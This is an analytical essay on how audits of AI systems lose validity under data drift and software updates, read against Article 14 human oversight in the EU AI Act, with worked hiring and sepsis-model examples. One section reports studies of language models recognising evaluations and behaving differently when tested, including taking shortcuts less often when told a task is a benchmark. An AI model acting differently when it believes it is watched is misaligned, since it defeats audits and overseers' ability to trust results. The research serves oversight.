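# Distribution Shift Between Audit and Deployment and Human Oversight Under the EU AI Act

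## What an audit establishes and what Article 14 requires

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sorts AI systems by the risk they pose. It bans a few practices, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems in areas such as hiring, credit and medical devices, and leaves most other software alone or under light disclosure duties. The company behind a high-risk system must show before release that the system meets the requirements, and under Article 14 people must be able to oversee it while it runs after release.

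An audit, meaning any structured evaluation that supports a decision to release or use an AI system, tests one version on one set of data. The people who later oversee the system work with whatever version is running and whatever cases arrive. Distribution shift is any difference between the test data and the data in use. Software updates create a further difference by changing the system itself.

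Suppose a company sells a CV-screening tool to employers. In spring 2028 it tests the tool on 1,000 past applications, all for office jobs, finds that it misjudges 80 of them, writes up the result and puts the product on the market. An employer buys it. For each vacancy, a recruiter sees a ranked list of applicants with a score beside each name, and may ignore the ranking. By autumn 2029 the employer is also hiring for warehouse jobs, and the seller has replaced the language model inside the tool. The recruiter's screen looks the same. Is the recruiter still overseeing the tool in the sense of Article 14, and how much can anyone still learn about the tool from the 2028 assessment?

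The company is invented, but the legal status of such a tool is fairly clear. In draft guidelines of May 2026, the European Commission classed tools that score and rank CVs as high-risk even where recruiters can override them, because the rankings remain a primary input to the decision. The Commission worried that such a tool could rank candidates of one gender or candidates with disabilities lower. The guidelines were still a draft in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026).

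### Who does what, and what a conformity assessment concludes

The Act divides the work among several parties, and Article 3 defines most of them. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up edition of the current text, sets out the definitions in full. The provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. In the example, the seller is the provider and the employer is the deployer. An employer that built a screening tool for its own use would be both. The Act has no defined term for the overseer and refers only to the people to whom the deployer assigns human oversight, in this case the recruiter.

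A conformity assessment is the procedure for showing whether a high-risk system meets the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act. These include Article 14 on human oversight, as well as requirements on risk management, data quality, technical documentation, accuracy and robustness. So in the 2028 assessment, the provider concluded, before any customer used the product, that people would be able to oversee it effectively.

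The limits of that conclusion are visible in the Act's own definitions. Testing data are used to confirm a system's expected performance *before* its release. "Intended purpose" means the use the provider had in mind, including the context and conditions given in the instructions, sales material and documentation. The assessment therefore applies to a particular version of the system, a particular body of test data with its measured results, and a declared set of conditions. The version, data and results together make up the audited baseline, and the assessment covers anything outside that baseline only by extrapolation.

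Providers of hiring tools assess their own systems, with no check by a notified body (an independent organisation that a member state has designated to carry out third-party assessments). According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, the same rule covers all systems under points 2 to 8 of Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses. Under *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*, the provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and verifies that its development process and post-market monitoring match that documentation. No step calls for a trial with a customer's own applicants or recruiters.

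Biometric systems get more outside scrutiny. Their providers may assess themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards (official European technical standards that carry a presumption of compliance) or equivalent Commission specifications. Otherwise a notified body must examine the quality management system and the technical documentation (European Commission, *Annex VII*). For AI inside products such as medical devices, the assessment follows the law for that product. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, question whether these product-law procedures suit risks specific to AI. All four work at Germany's national accreditation body but write in their own name.

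The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that one harmonised standard for high-risk systems has been published, on quality management, and that the rest are still in development. If there is still no standard on oversight in 2028, the provider in the example will have to decide for itself what "effective" oversight means and then certify that it has achieved it.

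### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Article 14(1) requires providers to design and develop high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use" (European Commission, *Article 14*, official text as of 27 July 2026). The duty applies to design and development, but the standard is effective oversight during use, which may last for years.

The word "effectively" in Article 14 sets a demanding standard. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper on the roles people can play around a running AI system, contrasts effective oversight with an arrangement in which a person must approve each output and approves them all. That person takes part in every decision without overseeing the system. According to the paper, an overseer watches the process and can step in, but does not have to take part in each decision. A recruiter who clicks "approve"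 on every shortlist is therefore not an overseer merely by clicking. Article 14 is less strict about the division of roles. One of its provisions covers tools that make recommendations to human decision-makers, where the same person will often both decide and oversee. Still, the paper is right that having a person in the workflow proves very little about whether anyone is overseeing the tool.

Under paragraph 2, human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, in particular risks that persist despite the other requirements. It covers both normal use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. If the screening tool is less accurate on warehouse applicants than it was on the 2028 test set, the recruiter is one of the people the Act relies on to limit the harm.

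Paragraph 3 requires the measures to be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, and describes two types. The provider may build a measure into the system, such as a warning when the tool has too little information to score someone, or identify a measure for the deployer to carry out, such as a second reading of a sample of rejected CVs. In either case, the provider must identify the measure before the system goes on the market.

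Paragraphs 1 and 3 are in tension, because paragraph 1 sets a standard for the whole period of use, while paragraph 3 has the provider choose the means of meeting it at the start. A better reading of the article is that the provider must choose measures that will keep working as conditions change, including measures that help the overseer notice the change. A narrower reading, under which the measures need only look adequate on release day, fits the wording of paragraph 1 badly. But paragraph 3 does not explain how to choose lasting measures or require the provider to revisit its choice. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), which turns the Act's requirements into checklist questions for builders and users of hiring tools, addresses this gap with a question about whether provider and deployer have an ongoing feedback mechanism for refining the oversight measures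 as new risks emerge. That is sensible advice, but it goes beyond the text of paragraph 3.

Paragraph 4 lists what the overseer must be in a position to do. The provider has to supply the system in such a way that the overseer can, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to spot and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
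- (b) stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- (c) interpret the output correctly, with whatever tools and methods of interpretation are available;
- (d) decide in any given situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt, with a "stop" button or something similar.

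Changes after an audit affect some of these five capacities more than others. An update does not impair the stop button or the recruiter's right to disregard a ranking. But points (a) and (c) depend on knowledge of how a particular version performs on a particular kind of case. Suppose the instructions state, based on the 2028 tests, that the tool is weak on applicants with career breaks and that a score above 70 usually means a suitable candidate. With a new model and a new mix of vacancies, either statement may be false, and the recruiter cannot tell from the score alone. This also weakens point (d), because the power to override is of little use to a recruiter who no longer knows when to use it.

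Point (a) covers unexpected performance, but a person can recognize performance as unexpected only if they have a sound expectation to compare it with, and that expectation comes from the audited baseline. Point (b) covers only awareness of automation bias, and people who are aware of the bias may still be subject to it. Whether overseers catch a system's errors is an empirical question that the legal text cannot settle.

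Paragraph 5 applies only to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. It requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it, unless EU or national law considers this disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum.

### The deployer's side

Providers must make oversight possible, and Article 26 places a corresponding duty on deployers. Paragraph 2, as given on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes the provider as responsible for development and design, and the deployer for organisational implementation. The paper also argues that this division can shift. AI agents carry out long tasks with little supervision,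 so stepping in after something has gone wrong may not be effective enough. The requirement that oversight be "effective" would then place further design duties on the provider.

In the example, competence means that the recruiter can judge an application without the tool. Authority means that the recruiter can set the ranking aside without having to justify it to a manager who bought the tool to save time. Support presumably includes enough hours to read CVs that the tool has ranked low. The paragraph sets no interval for renewing the training and has no explicit rule to retrain after each update. The word "necessary" arguably requires renewal anyway, since training on a version no longer in use is hardly the training the job needs.

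Under the 2026 amendments to the Act, Article 4 requires providers and deployers to take measures that support their staff's AI literacy, but expressly does not require them to guarantee any particular level in any individual. Article 26(2) kept its stricter wording, so deployers must still assign oversight of a high-risk system to someone with the necessary competence.

Article 26(4) requires a deployer, to the extent that it controls the input data, to ensure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. The employer controls which vacancies it runs through the tool, so it would be responsible if it used the tool for warehouse jobs when the provider specified office jobs. It does not control who applies or how applicants write. Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system in operation, a duty linked to the provider's own monitoring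 after release.

### When the duties start

Neither article applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, starting with the uses in Annex III. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems, which include hiring, credit scoring, education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices, toys and lifts.

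The legislators chose fixed dates instead of tying them to the publication of standards, so *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (Legal 500, 2026) advises companies not to plan on a further extension. Both dates still stood on 3 December 2026, when *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (William Fry, 2026) repeated them.

Under the Act's transitional rule, a high-risk system that reaches the market before the high-risk rules start to apply to it is exempt from them unless its design later changes significantly. The exemption covers the type and model, so if one unit was lawfully sold before that date, later units of the same design are exempt too. (Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.) A screening tool first sold in 2026 could therefore run unaltered in private companies into the 2030s without ever undergoing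 a conformity assessment, however much the applicants came to differ from its test data. If the provider redesigned the tool to keep up with them, the full set of requirements would apply. For systems already subject to the rules, a "substantial modification" triggers a new assessment, and this also means a change to the system.

### Separating the update from the drift

Article 3 does not define distribution shift, drift or update, so this section defines them. Distribution shift is any difference between the data a system was tested on and the data it meets in use, and it can exist from the first day. Drift is distribution shift that develops over time while the system stays the same. An update is any change to the system, such as retraining, a new underlying model, a reworded prompt or a different cut-off score. The employer's move into warehouse hiring produces drift, and the provider's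 replacement of the language model is an update. Both happened before autumn 2029, and the recruiter sees only a tool that seems to have got worse.

A little notation separates them. Let f stand for a system and P for a population of cases, each consisting of an input x (a CV and a vacancy) and a correct answer y (whether the applicant is suitable). The expected error of f on P is

R(f, P) = the average of loss(f(x), y) over cases drawn from P,

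where the loss is 1 if the system gets the case wrong and 0 if it gets it right. R is then simply an error rate. An audit can only estimate it from a sample. With 80 errors in 1,000 CVs the estimate is 8%, and the usual 95% margin is about 1.7 percentage points either way.

Write f₀ for the audited version and P₀ for the population behind its test data, f₁ for the version now running and P₁ for the cases now arriving. The audit measured R(f₀, P₀). The employer lives with R(f₁, P₁). Adding and subtracting R(f₀, P₁), the error the old version would make on today's cases, splits the difference into two parts:

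R(f₁, P₁) − R(f₀, P₀) = [R(f₁, P₁) − R(f₀, P₁)] + [R(f₀, P₁) − R(f₀, P₀)]

The bracket that compares f₁ with f₀ holds the cases constant and changes the system, so it measures the effect of the update. The bracket that compares P₁ with P₀ holds the system constant and changes the cases, so it measures the effect of the drift. Suppose the true error rates in the example are these:

| | Cases like the 2028 test set (P₀) | Applications in autumn 2029 (P₁) |
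|---|---|---|
| Audited version (f₀) | 8% | 15% |
| Running version (f₁) | 7% | 13% |

The error rate the recruiter faces has risen from 8% to 13%. The update effect is 13 − 15 = −2 points and the drift effect is 15 − 8 = +7 points, so the new model reduced errors, but by less than the change in applicants increased them. A provider that re-ran only its old test set would see the error rate fall from 8% to 7% and could truthfully announce an improvement, even though the recruiter's tool had an error rate over 60% higher than the audit had found.

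The split between the update and drift depends on which cases are used to measure the update. On the old test cases, the new model gains 1 point instead of 2, which would leave 13 − 7 = 6 points to drift. The total is 5 either way. Measuring the update on current cases makes more sense for oversight, since those are the cases the recruiter sees, but it requires R(f₀, P₁), the only figure in the table that nobody gets by default. To learn it, someone must keep the audited version, run it on recent applications, and find out which of its judgments were right.

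The total error rate can also mislead when it stays the same, because the mistakes may fall on different people. If the new model had reached 8% on the 2029 applications, the drift effect would have been +7, the update effect would have been −7, and the error rate would have matched the audit exactly. But a recruiter who had learned to double-check applicants with career breaks, because the 2028 version made mistakes on them, might then be double-checking the wrong applicants.

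## When conditions of use differ from the test data

In the CV example, drift raised the error rate by 7 percentage points although nobody had modified the tool. The cases had changed, and the next step is to establish how they differ.

A population of cases has a joint distribution P(x, y), the probability of each combination of an input x and a correct answer y. It factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

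P(x) is how common each kind of input is. P(y | x) is the chance that each possible answer is correct for a given input, such as the chance that an applicant with a particular CV suits a particular vacancy. P(y) is the base rate, the overall share of positive cases. P(x | y) is how common each kind of input is among positive cases and among negative cases.

### Inputs, outcomes and base rates

Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y | x) stays the same. The employer's move into warehouse hiring is an example. What makes a good clerk or a good warehouse worker has not changed, but the tool now receives many CVs of a kind missing from its test set. If the audited version misjudges 8% of office applications and 22% of warehouse applications, and half the applications in autumn 2029 are for warehouse jobs, its overall error rate is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 22 = 15%, the figure in the earlier table.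 The tool was always weak on warehouse CVs, but the 2028 test could not reveal this because it contained none. An audit that reports error rates by type of vacancy at least lets an employer recompute the total for its own mix, provided that the test set included every type.

Concept drift is a change in P(y | x). Suppose the employer replaces its warehouse software, so that experience with the old package is no longer an advantage. The same CV for the same advertised job now has a different correct answer. Recomputing the overall error rate for a new mix of vacancies does not help, because the error rates for each type of vacancy are out of date. Concept drift also does not show in the CVs, so somebody has to find out how the people hired performed in the job.

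Label shift is a change in the base rate P(y) while P(x | y) stays the same. For example, an employer might receive far more unsuitable applications after a job site introduces one-click applying. Suitable and unsuitable applicants each look the same as before, but the proportion of suitable applicants falls from 20% to 5%.

Suppose the tool flags applicants it rates as suitable, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Sensitivity is the share of suitable applicants it flags, and specificity is the share of unsuitable applicants it leaves unflagged. Each describes the tool's behaviour within one group, so label shift leaves both of them alone. It does alter the proportion of flags that are correct, which statisticians call the positive predictive value. With base rate π,

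positive predictive value = (sensitivity × π) / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)).

Out of every 1,000 applications:

| | 20% suitable | 5% suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable, flagged | 160 | 40 |
| Suitable, missed | 40 | 10 |
| Unsuitable, flagged | 80 | 95 |
| Unsuitable, not flagged | 720 | 855 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 160 / 240 = 67% | 40 / 135 = 30% |
| Overall error rate | 12% | 10.5% |

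A recruiter who had learned that two in three flags were correct would now find that fewer than one in three are. Yet the overall error rate has fallen, because the tool is wrong less often about unsuitable applicants than suitable ones, and there are now more unsuitable applicants. Anyone who watched only that rate would conclude that the tool had improved.

Real changes usually combine these patterns. When applicants start writing their letters with chatbots, the letters look different (covariate shift) and employers can infer less about an applicant from a polished letter (concept drift). Some authors use "concept drift" more broadly, for any change in data over time.

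### Sepsis alerts in American hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Every hospital ran the same formula because the model's coefficients were fixed, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes.

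A common measure of such a model is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported values of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021 Andrew Wong and others at the University of Michigan tested the model on their own patients' records and got 0.63. External validations have given values from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

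Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals could tune to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest several reasons for the first version's poor performance, including its use of antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so a high score may partly reflect the doctor's own judgement. Ordering habits can also differ between hospitals.

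The same team tested the second version on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, using scores the software had produced in live use. Epic reported figures of 0.83 to 0.86 for this version. The results below use the score threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases in each health system.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis rate among encounters analysed | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
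| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that caught 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Share of alerts that were correct | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The developer's AUROC claim held up, and the model exceeded it at two systems. It also had a higher AUROC than the first version at every site (the old model scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients). MetroHealth had the best AUROC and specificity, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than at Oregon because sepsis was less common at MetroHealth. With the same sensitivity and specificity at Oregon's sepsis rate, about half of MetroHealth's alerts would have been correct instead of a fifth.

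The cut-off scores matter just as much to the people who read them. A score of 20 was above the 60% line at Michigan and well below it at Emory, so a nurse who moved between the two would have to relearn what a score means.

The study has limits, most of which it acknowledges. Every site tuned the model locally before use, so the results do not show how the untuned version would have performed. Michigan's figures leave out 30% of its sepsis cases, because the model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. The alerts may also have prompted doctors to order cultures and antibiotics, and the researchers used those orders to identify sepsis cases, which could make the model look more accurate than it was. They collected their data straight after installation, in one case for only two months, so the study provides little evidence of how the model performs as it ages. By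 August 2025, Epic counted 95 organisations with 731 hospitals on the new version. More than 100 organisations were still using the original.

### How models age

The cases a model is used on can differ between hospitals from the first day, and they can also change over time. *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) reports an early systematic test of the effect of time. The researchers paired four standard types of prediction model with 32 datasets covering weather, delays for hospital patients, flight delays and share prices. For each pair, they simulated 20,000 releases. In each one, they trained a model on one year of data up to a random date, left it unchanged for a random period, and then divided its error on the new data by its error at the start. A ratio of 1 meant that the error had not changed.

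Performance degraded in 91% of the 128 model-dataset pairs, even though the study had selected datasets without abrupt changes and models that predicted well at first. Some models got worse gradually. Others worked well for about a year and then failed quickly. In others, the typical error stayed low while the spread of errors widened, so an average would have hidden the problem.

There were exceptions. On one dataset, a neural network began to fail after about a year, while a simple linear model with the same training and test data stayed accurate. Some errors stayed almost unchanged for several years despite a downward trend in patient numbers and strong seasonal swings in the weather. Vela and colleagues conclude that data drift alone cannot explain a model's failures or serve as the signal for retraining it.

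The second half of that conclusion is sound, since how much a given change in the data hurts performance depends on the model. The first half needs qualifying, because a fixed model's expected error cannot change unless P(x, y) changes. P(y | x) can change even when a chart of the target variable over time looks stable, which probably explains why the models failed on data that looked stable.

The 91% counts pairs that showed any degradation among small forecasting models that nobody retrained. It does not estimate how many deployed systems fail. In 2026 Wong and colleagues called drift after installation a widely recognised challenge in medicine with no standard solution. They had in mind a feedback loop that Vela's simulations could not contain, in which clinicians change their behaviour because of the model.

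### What Article 42(1) presumes

Under Article 10(4) of the AI Act, the datasets behind a high-risk system must take account of the particular features of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the provider intends people to use it, as far as the intended purpose requires. If the provider has trained and tested the system on data reflecting that setting, the law presumes under Article 42(1) that the system meets this requirement.

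The presumption is sensible, because a model tuned and tested on a hospital's own patients will probably work better there than one from elsewhere, and the sepsis results are consistent with that. But the presumption covers only the data requirement in Article 10(4), not Article 15, which requires an appropriate level of accuracy and consistent performance throughout the system's lifecycle. A provider could use the right kind of data, find that the tool works badly on it, and still benefit from the presumption.

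Article 42(1) also doesn't specify how narrowly to define the setting. For a sepsis model, the setting could be European hospitals in general or a single hospital with its own sepsis rate and test-ordering habits. Going by the four American systems, differences between hospitals are large enough to double the share of correct alerts. The word "trained" also causes difficulty for tools built on a general-purpose model, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products. The seller of the CV tool may test it on applications from German office workers, but another company trained the language model inside it on text from everywhere. On a strict reading, the seller cannot use the presumption and has to show compliance with Article 10(4) in the ordinary way.

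Article 42(1) bases its presumption on the data the provider used, with no expiry date and no requirement that the data still reflect the setting. If warehouse applicants replace office applicants, or the base rate falls to 5%, the data that supported the presumption in 2028 are still the data the provider used. One might argue that the presumption lapses once the data no longer reflect the intended setting, but the wording does not settle the point. Providers also write the description of the intended setting themselves. A narrow description, such as "office vacancies in Germany", makes the match easy to prove and leaves an employer that hires for warehouses outside the intended purpose. Article 3, in Osborne Clarke's edition of the Act, defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, so poor results on warehouse CVs might not count as poor performance.

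### When a model can tell a test from real use

Even test data from exactly the right setting differ from real use in that they belong to a test. Large language models can often detect that they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. In the terms used above, the difference between test and real inputs is a form of covariate shift. The input x includes traces of the situation that produced it, and those traces differ between audit and use. If the model's behaviour depends on them, R(f₀, P₀) and R(f₀, P₁) differ even when the tasks are identical.

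The most direct way to measure whether a model can tell a test from real use is to ask it. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of model conversations and coding sessions, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. They asked models up to five yes-or-no questions about where each record came from, and scored the record by the share of answers that pointed to a test. Across 12 models, the AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each commercial family, the newest model did best. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues had found AUROCs of up to 0.83 with a similar method, and 0.95 on agentic tasks, in which a model acts through tools.

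Such figures are less reliable than they look. Li and colleagues found that 11.25% of the variation in scores for real-use records depended on which model wrote the record, because all the judging models took Claude's style as a sign of real use. Questions that worked well for one model could also understate another's ability by up to 0.08. More fundamentally, a model that can recognise a test when asked may never consider whether it is being tested while it works. Li and colleagues treat their result as an upper bound on the ability and do not examine how it affects behaviour.

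A second method is to read what the model writes while it reasons and count the runs in which it mentions a test, which gives a lower bound on how often it recognizes one. Li's team cites Anthropic's system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a model) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the rate in safety evaluations with the rate in deployment traffic. It finds similar rates except in the test of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to defeat a model's safeguards. It also cautions that a model's silence does not show that it is unaware of being tested.

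Measurements inside the model support that caution. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six models with downloadable weights and found in each a direction in internal activity that separates test prompts from ordinary chat, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of recognising a test, and the correlation between the internal signal and such written signs never exceeded 0.19. Some of the internal signal may reflect the difference in style between benchmark questions and chat messages. Even so, probing a model's internal activity and reading its answers do not measure the same thing.

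Models' awareness that they are being tested seems to be rising by every measure. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness to near the level of American ones within months. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic called the rates "significant, and not always verbalized". For Mythos 5.2, the company used tools that read the model's internal activity. In 43% of audit records, these tools linked recognition of a test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the card gives almost no indication of which way those choices went or by how much, which readers would need to know to correct the other results.

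### How far recognition changes behaviour

A model that detects a test does not necessarily behave better in it. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations from anonymised records of Codex, the company's coding tool. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their written reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, against 4.6% to 23.5% in real use.

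When the model's reasoning correctly identified the test's aim as respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When its reasoning instead identified the aim as resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, it succeeded 22.8% of the time. This evidence is suggestive but not proof, because the guesses were not randomly assigned and the test cases only approximately matched real ones. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models that did better on the test also tended to do better in production. The test was therefore still useful for ranking models, but it gave the wrong level for each one, which makes it inadequate for an audit that has to certify a level of accuracy.

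Other evidence points in the expected direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, which it took in 34% of runs. The rate dropped to 7% when one added sentence stated that the task was part of a benchmark. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate hardly changed (57% without the sentence, 53% with it). This is a real experiment, because only the sentence varied, but it covers a single task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

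Anthropic also suppressed internal signals in a model, according to a system card passage reproduced in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. Misaligned behaviour rose moderately when the company suppressed one signal associated with testing, while suppressing other such signals, or random ones, had much smaller effects. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites earlier work by Sahar Abdelnabi and Ahmed Salem in which the size and even the direction of the change varied between models. Recognising a test can therefore alter behaviour, but nobody can yet apply a standard correction to audit results, because its direction varies across models and tasks.

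Developers have responded in part by publishing less. In the 2025 system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic withheld full results from one set of scenarios because it did not trust them to represent real behaviour. Heidari's paper mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model for a similar reason. Good results are as hard to interpret as bad ones. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reported that the rate at which its o3 model withheld or distorted information in tests fell from 13% to 0.4% after training with a new method. The company warned that better recognition of tests might account for part of the drop.

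A more promising approach is to make the test resemble use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers had a new model continue real conversations and used the results to predict how often it would misbehave after release. The model judged that it was being tested about as often in the simulation as in production, which was not true of traditional evaluations. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the rate after release more accurately than the previous model's record did in 8 of 11 cases. When the model uses tools, however, the researchers have to simulate the tools' replies, and OpenAI acknowledges that inconsistencies in those replies can still reveal the test.

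All of this work concerns general-purpose chatbots and coding agents, so how far it applies to hiring or medical tools can only be inferred. The CV tool receives one application at a time, in the same format in the 2028 test as in daily use, so the language model has few clues about whether it is being tested. The warehouse applicants are probably the larger problem for such a tool. An agent that searches for candidates, writes to them and books interviews may have more clues, because its provider would have to simulate much of its environment for the audit.

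## When the system itself is changed

An update changes the system itself, and the bracket R(f₁, P₁) − R(f₀, P₁) measures its effect. That notation treats f as a single object, but the CV tool has several parts, and different companies control them. It can be written as

f = (w, p, s, t),

where w stands for the model's weights (the numbers that training sets), p for the prompt and any tools the model can use, s for the safeguards that filter what goes in and comes out, and t for the cut-off score that puts an application on the shortlist. The 2028 audit measured one combination of the four. Replacing any of them creates a system that nobody has audited, even if the other three and the recruiter's screen stay the same.

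### Who changes which part

Daniel Schnurr groups such changes by layer in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank. The table below adapts his grouping and separates a provider's own model from a general-purpose model it rents, because the two have different owners.

| Layer | Who usually makes the change | Who learns of it | What the audit no longer covers |
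|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of the provider's own model | Provider, sometimes deployer | Whoever retrained it, and others only if told | Error rates, overall and by group |
| General-purpose model behind an interface | The model's developer | Provider, if the developer announces it; deployer often not | Almost everything, including the format of the output |
| Prompts and tools | Provider, sometimes deployer | Usually only the team that made the change | How the model does the task and what information it draws on |
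| Safeguards and filters | Model developer or provider | Usually only the company that made the change | Which cases get no answer, or an altered one |
| Thresholds | Deployer | The manager who changed the setting, perhaps not the overseer | How many cases the system flags and how many flags are correct |

Retraining means training a model again, usually on newer data. Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on a smaller set of examples for a particular task. In one of Schnurr's examples, an HR department retrains its screening tool on the latest twelve months of applications, and accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups, which might not show in the overall error rate.

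Changes to prompts and tools are easy to overlook because they do not require a software release. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning a fixed set of tests whenever the model version, the prompt templates or the method of ranking retrieved documents changes, and after major updates to the documents themselves. If the CV tool looks up the employer's job descriptions, an HR manager who rewrites them changes the tool's output. Safeguards can also have side effects. If the provider adds a filter that blocks health information to protect privacy, applicants who mention a disability might receive no score.

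A threshold is the simplest thing to change. In the earlier example with 200 suitable people among 1,000 applicants, 160 of the tool's 240 flags were correct. Suppose the HR department lowers the threshold, so that the tool flags 90% of suitable applicants instead of 80%, and 25% of unsuitable ones instead of 10%. It then flags 180 + 200 = 380 people, of whom 47% are suitable instead of 67%, and the overall error rate rises from 12% to 22%. The employer may have a good reason for this, since the tool now misses 20 suitable people instead of 40. The provider could have covered the change in its audit by reporting results for a range of thresholds, which requires no additional test cases because the underlying scores stay the same.

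### A new version of a rented model

Providers that rent a general-purpose model have the least control over updates. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 the same tasks. They call the differences "drift", although the system itself had changed.

| Task | March version | June version |
|---|---|---|
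| Prime and composite numbers told apart | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Sensitive questions answered directly | 21% | 5% |
| Code that ran exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| Code that worked once the text around it was removed | 52% | 70% |
| US medical licensing questions answered correctly | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Questions needing several sources, answered correctly by an agent | 1.2% | 37.8% |

Not all the changes were for the worse, and some of the biggest concerned format. The June version wrote better code but wrapped it in formatting marks that stopped it from running. On questions that needed several sources, the agent software sometimes could not read the March version's answers, even when they were right.

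Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, that the study had measured a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. A model acquires its abilities in a long and expensive first phase of training, and later fine-tuning affects whether a given prompt brings them out. The study's first version had tested only prime numbers. When the two tried 500 composite numbers, the March model called almost all of them prime, while the June model called almost every number composite, and neither was really checking for divisors.

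Chen and colleagues added composite numbers to the test, and the March version still scored 84%. This does not fully answer the objection, because Narayanan and Kapoor had used only composites without a small divisor, whereas Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000. More than four-fifths of those are divisible by 2, 3 or 5, so the March version could have identified these and guessed "prime" for the rest. The June version had mostly stopped writing out its reasoning, even though the prompt asked for it, and the average answer fell from 638 characters in March to 4 in June. A different prompt might have restored its performance. James Zou, who co-wrote the paper, told Scientific American in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

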